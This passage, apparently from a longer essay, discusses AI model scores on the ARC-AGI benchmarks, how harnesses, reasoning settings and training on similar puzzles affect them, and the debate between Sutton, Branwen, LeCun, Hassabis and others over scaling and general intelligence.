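| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed the reasoning setting when its memory was intact. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness and reasoning at maximum. It also cautions against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, as many news reports did, including TNW's own. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

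The higher score is still legitimate, because compaction contains no human knowledge of the games, and a person who plays them also remembers why they made their last move. In tests with Duke University, by contrast, Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had written for one particular game. That harness contained human knowledge of the game, as Deep Blue's chips did of chess. The Decoder reports that with it, the model scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he accepts general settings that every customer can use and rejects software built for the benchmark.

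Astra was also efficient. At its maximum setting with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols.

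ARC Prize does not call Astra generally intelligent. It reserves the term for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike much of life, the games are small, always respond to an action in the same way, and have definite goals. The efficiency figure also covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts experience, meaning the actions taken in the new game, but not priors, such as the trillions of tokens or the practice games a model may have trained on beforehand. Although the test limits how much prior knowledge a player needs, it cannot prevent a player from having more.

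### What changed besides size

Computation at answer time affected scores. The early o3 gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 when it could use more of it on each puzzle. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 45 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the low one, though it did worse on low than with no reasoning. Memory also affected the scores of both Sol and Astra. The weights stayed the same in each of these comparisons, so model size cannot explain the differences.

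Reinforcement learning probably also explains much of the progress on ARC-AGI, because the first big jump in scores came from models trained with rewards to reason. But these models started from large pretrained networks. A model can't learn from rewards unless it sometimes succeeds, so scale may have made the reinforcement learning possible.

Practice on similar puzzles is the hardest factor to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully made fixed puzzles become vulnerable once developers collect training data aimed at them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights that the company trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single chip. By the company's account, the network solved about 76 per cent of the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with two guesses allowed for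 each. GPT-3 was more than 2,000 times as large and scored zero on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's network can do nothing except ARC puzzles, and it scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. So a narrow model can get a high score on a test of general intelligence if its developers know the form of the test in advance.

The same doubt applies to Opus 5, though less strongly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and has not explained the improvement. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks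 these results are consistent with training on games of the same genre. His test cannot show what Anthropic used in training, and it provides no evidence about Astra.

Measuring the effect of scale alone would require training several models that differ only in size and testing them all with the same harness. Jones could do this for Hex because he trained every agent himself. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the number of weights in their leading models, the contents of the training data or the amount of reinforcement learning, and successive models probably differ in all three. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent came from scale.

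The ARC results still count against the strong claim in its 2020 form, because years of larger pretrained models brought little progress on these puzzles and the rapid gains followed changes in method. They count just as much against the view that language models are a dead end, because systems built on language models were mastering the test by 2026. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* recalls a 2024 podcast interview in which Chollet, who created the test, argued that OpenAI had delayed general intelligence by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to language models.

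### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the historical argument for scale in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could scale with computation without limit. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like to see their own insights at work.

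AlphaZero is an excellent example of this pattern. Deep Blue, which Sutton also cites, is a weaker one because its developers wrote so much of its chess knowledge by hand.

The essay also supports less than people often claim. Sutton argued that methods which exploit computation will win, but that does not mean any particular one is sufficient. In a 2025 interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, he doubted that language models were the right method. He said they learn to imitate what people write, whereas an intelligent agent should learn from the consequences of its own actions. On that view, the change that helped with ARC was a step towards his preferred method.

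The strong claim comes more from Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after GPT-3. Branwen argued that a simple network trained on enough varied data will develop sophisticated abilities because they are the easiest way to keep reducing its loss. A model first learns spelling, then grammar, then facts. Once it has learned the easy patterns, its remaining errors occur where a good prediction depends on following an argument or working out what a character knows. A drop of 0.1 in the loss may look trivial but require most of what people mean by reasoning.

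This part of the argument suggests what the last improvements might consist of, which the scaling law does not specify, but it is also the hardest part to verify. The training text has to contain problems that require the ability in question, and the network has to find the general solution rather than many special ones. Raventós and colleagues showed on a small scale that more data of the same kind can favour either outcome, depending on how varied the tasks are.

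In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community about the future of the field and received 475 responses. *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Respondents were self-selected and mostly academics, and they answered before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-2. They also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. Someone could expect general intelligence within a few years and still answer "unlikely" because they thought it would take another new idea.

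People inside the leading companies tend to be more confident, and they have more to gain from that confidence. In a debate with Yann LeCun, the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown argued that next-token prediction is a simple rule that, when scaled up massively, produces complex behaviour that people recognise as understanding. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's best-known AI researcher, thinks that language models alone will never be enough.

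### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

LeCun has also attacked the goal of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in late 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because the phrase refers to human intelligence, which is specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

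LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that evolution tuned people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen. He represents the peak of what a human can learn about chess, yet a program that beats him is not especially hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun said on the podcast that this is because people lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

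Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but his point is about what a system could learn in principle. He regards human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation given enough time and memory. He therefore thinks they can learn anything computable if they also have the data. He finds it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone play it as well as Carlsen does.

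Goldfeder and colleagues reply that abilities under ideal conditions are irrelevant. With limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also give a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, in which a system with a fixed amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or divide it among infinitely many, leaving almost none for each.

The energy argument works only if tasks have nothing in common. When learning one task helps with another, as naming objects helped LLaVA answer questions about them, the energy used to learn the first also contributes to the second. The argument does rule out a finite system that excels at every computable task, but Hassabis had not claimed that one exists. He meant potential generality, or what a learner could acquire, while his opponents meant what a real learner achieves. Much of the remaining disagreement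 is over whether the human range is wide enough to be called "general".

Even if LeCun is right about people, that would not mean scaling will fail. If nothing can be general, no method can produce general intelligence, and scaling is no worse than any other. The strong claim would only need to say "as broad as a person" instead of "general". His real objection to scaling is that the world is too complicated for a model to learn by breaking it into tokens. He favours networks that learn to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan.

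Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the idea of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence can learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and can also handle tasks that people can't. The group would judge it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This measure is close to Chollet's efficiency, although they criticise him for calling human ability "general". ARC-AGI-3 measures something similar within its small games, and a descendant of the language models that LeCun distrusts now adapts to those games in fewer actions than most people.

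### Abilities that fit no single scale

Both sides still speak as if systems could be more or less general on a single scale, a view that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them.

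Suppose model A scores 90 on language tasks and 30 on games, and model B scores 60 on both. With equal weights they tie at 60. A leads 72 to 60 if language counts for 70 per cent, and B leads 60 to 48 if games do. The order changes with the weights even though the models stay the same, and adding other tasks, such as vision or grasping objects, could change it again.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that comparing AI with people does not solve the problem, because human abilities are one particular mixture. People easily learn to speak, but they have tiny working memories and cannot sense electric fields in water as some fish can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to show "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman skill and errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. GPT-5.5, a capable model that did badly at both chess and ARC-AGI-3, fits this description well.

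One could object that a rough composite is often good enough. People compare the health of two patients without an agreed formula, and a current language model is broader than Deep Blue under almost any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. Their argument is strongest when each side is better than the other at some tasks, as with people and the best models of 2026.

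A single test is limited evidence of general ability. Every intelligent system has blind spots, so an obvious mistake does not show that a system lacks broad ability, and the scores below 1 per cent in March 2026 were weaker evidence against language models than they seemed. Success at one kind of task does not guarantee success at others either. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, high scores may go along with wider abilities, but nobody has established that the same correlation holds for machines. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is excellent evidence that it can work out the rules of small unfamiliar games, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a task with no fixed rules.
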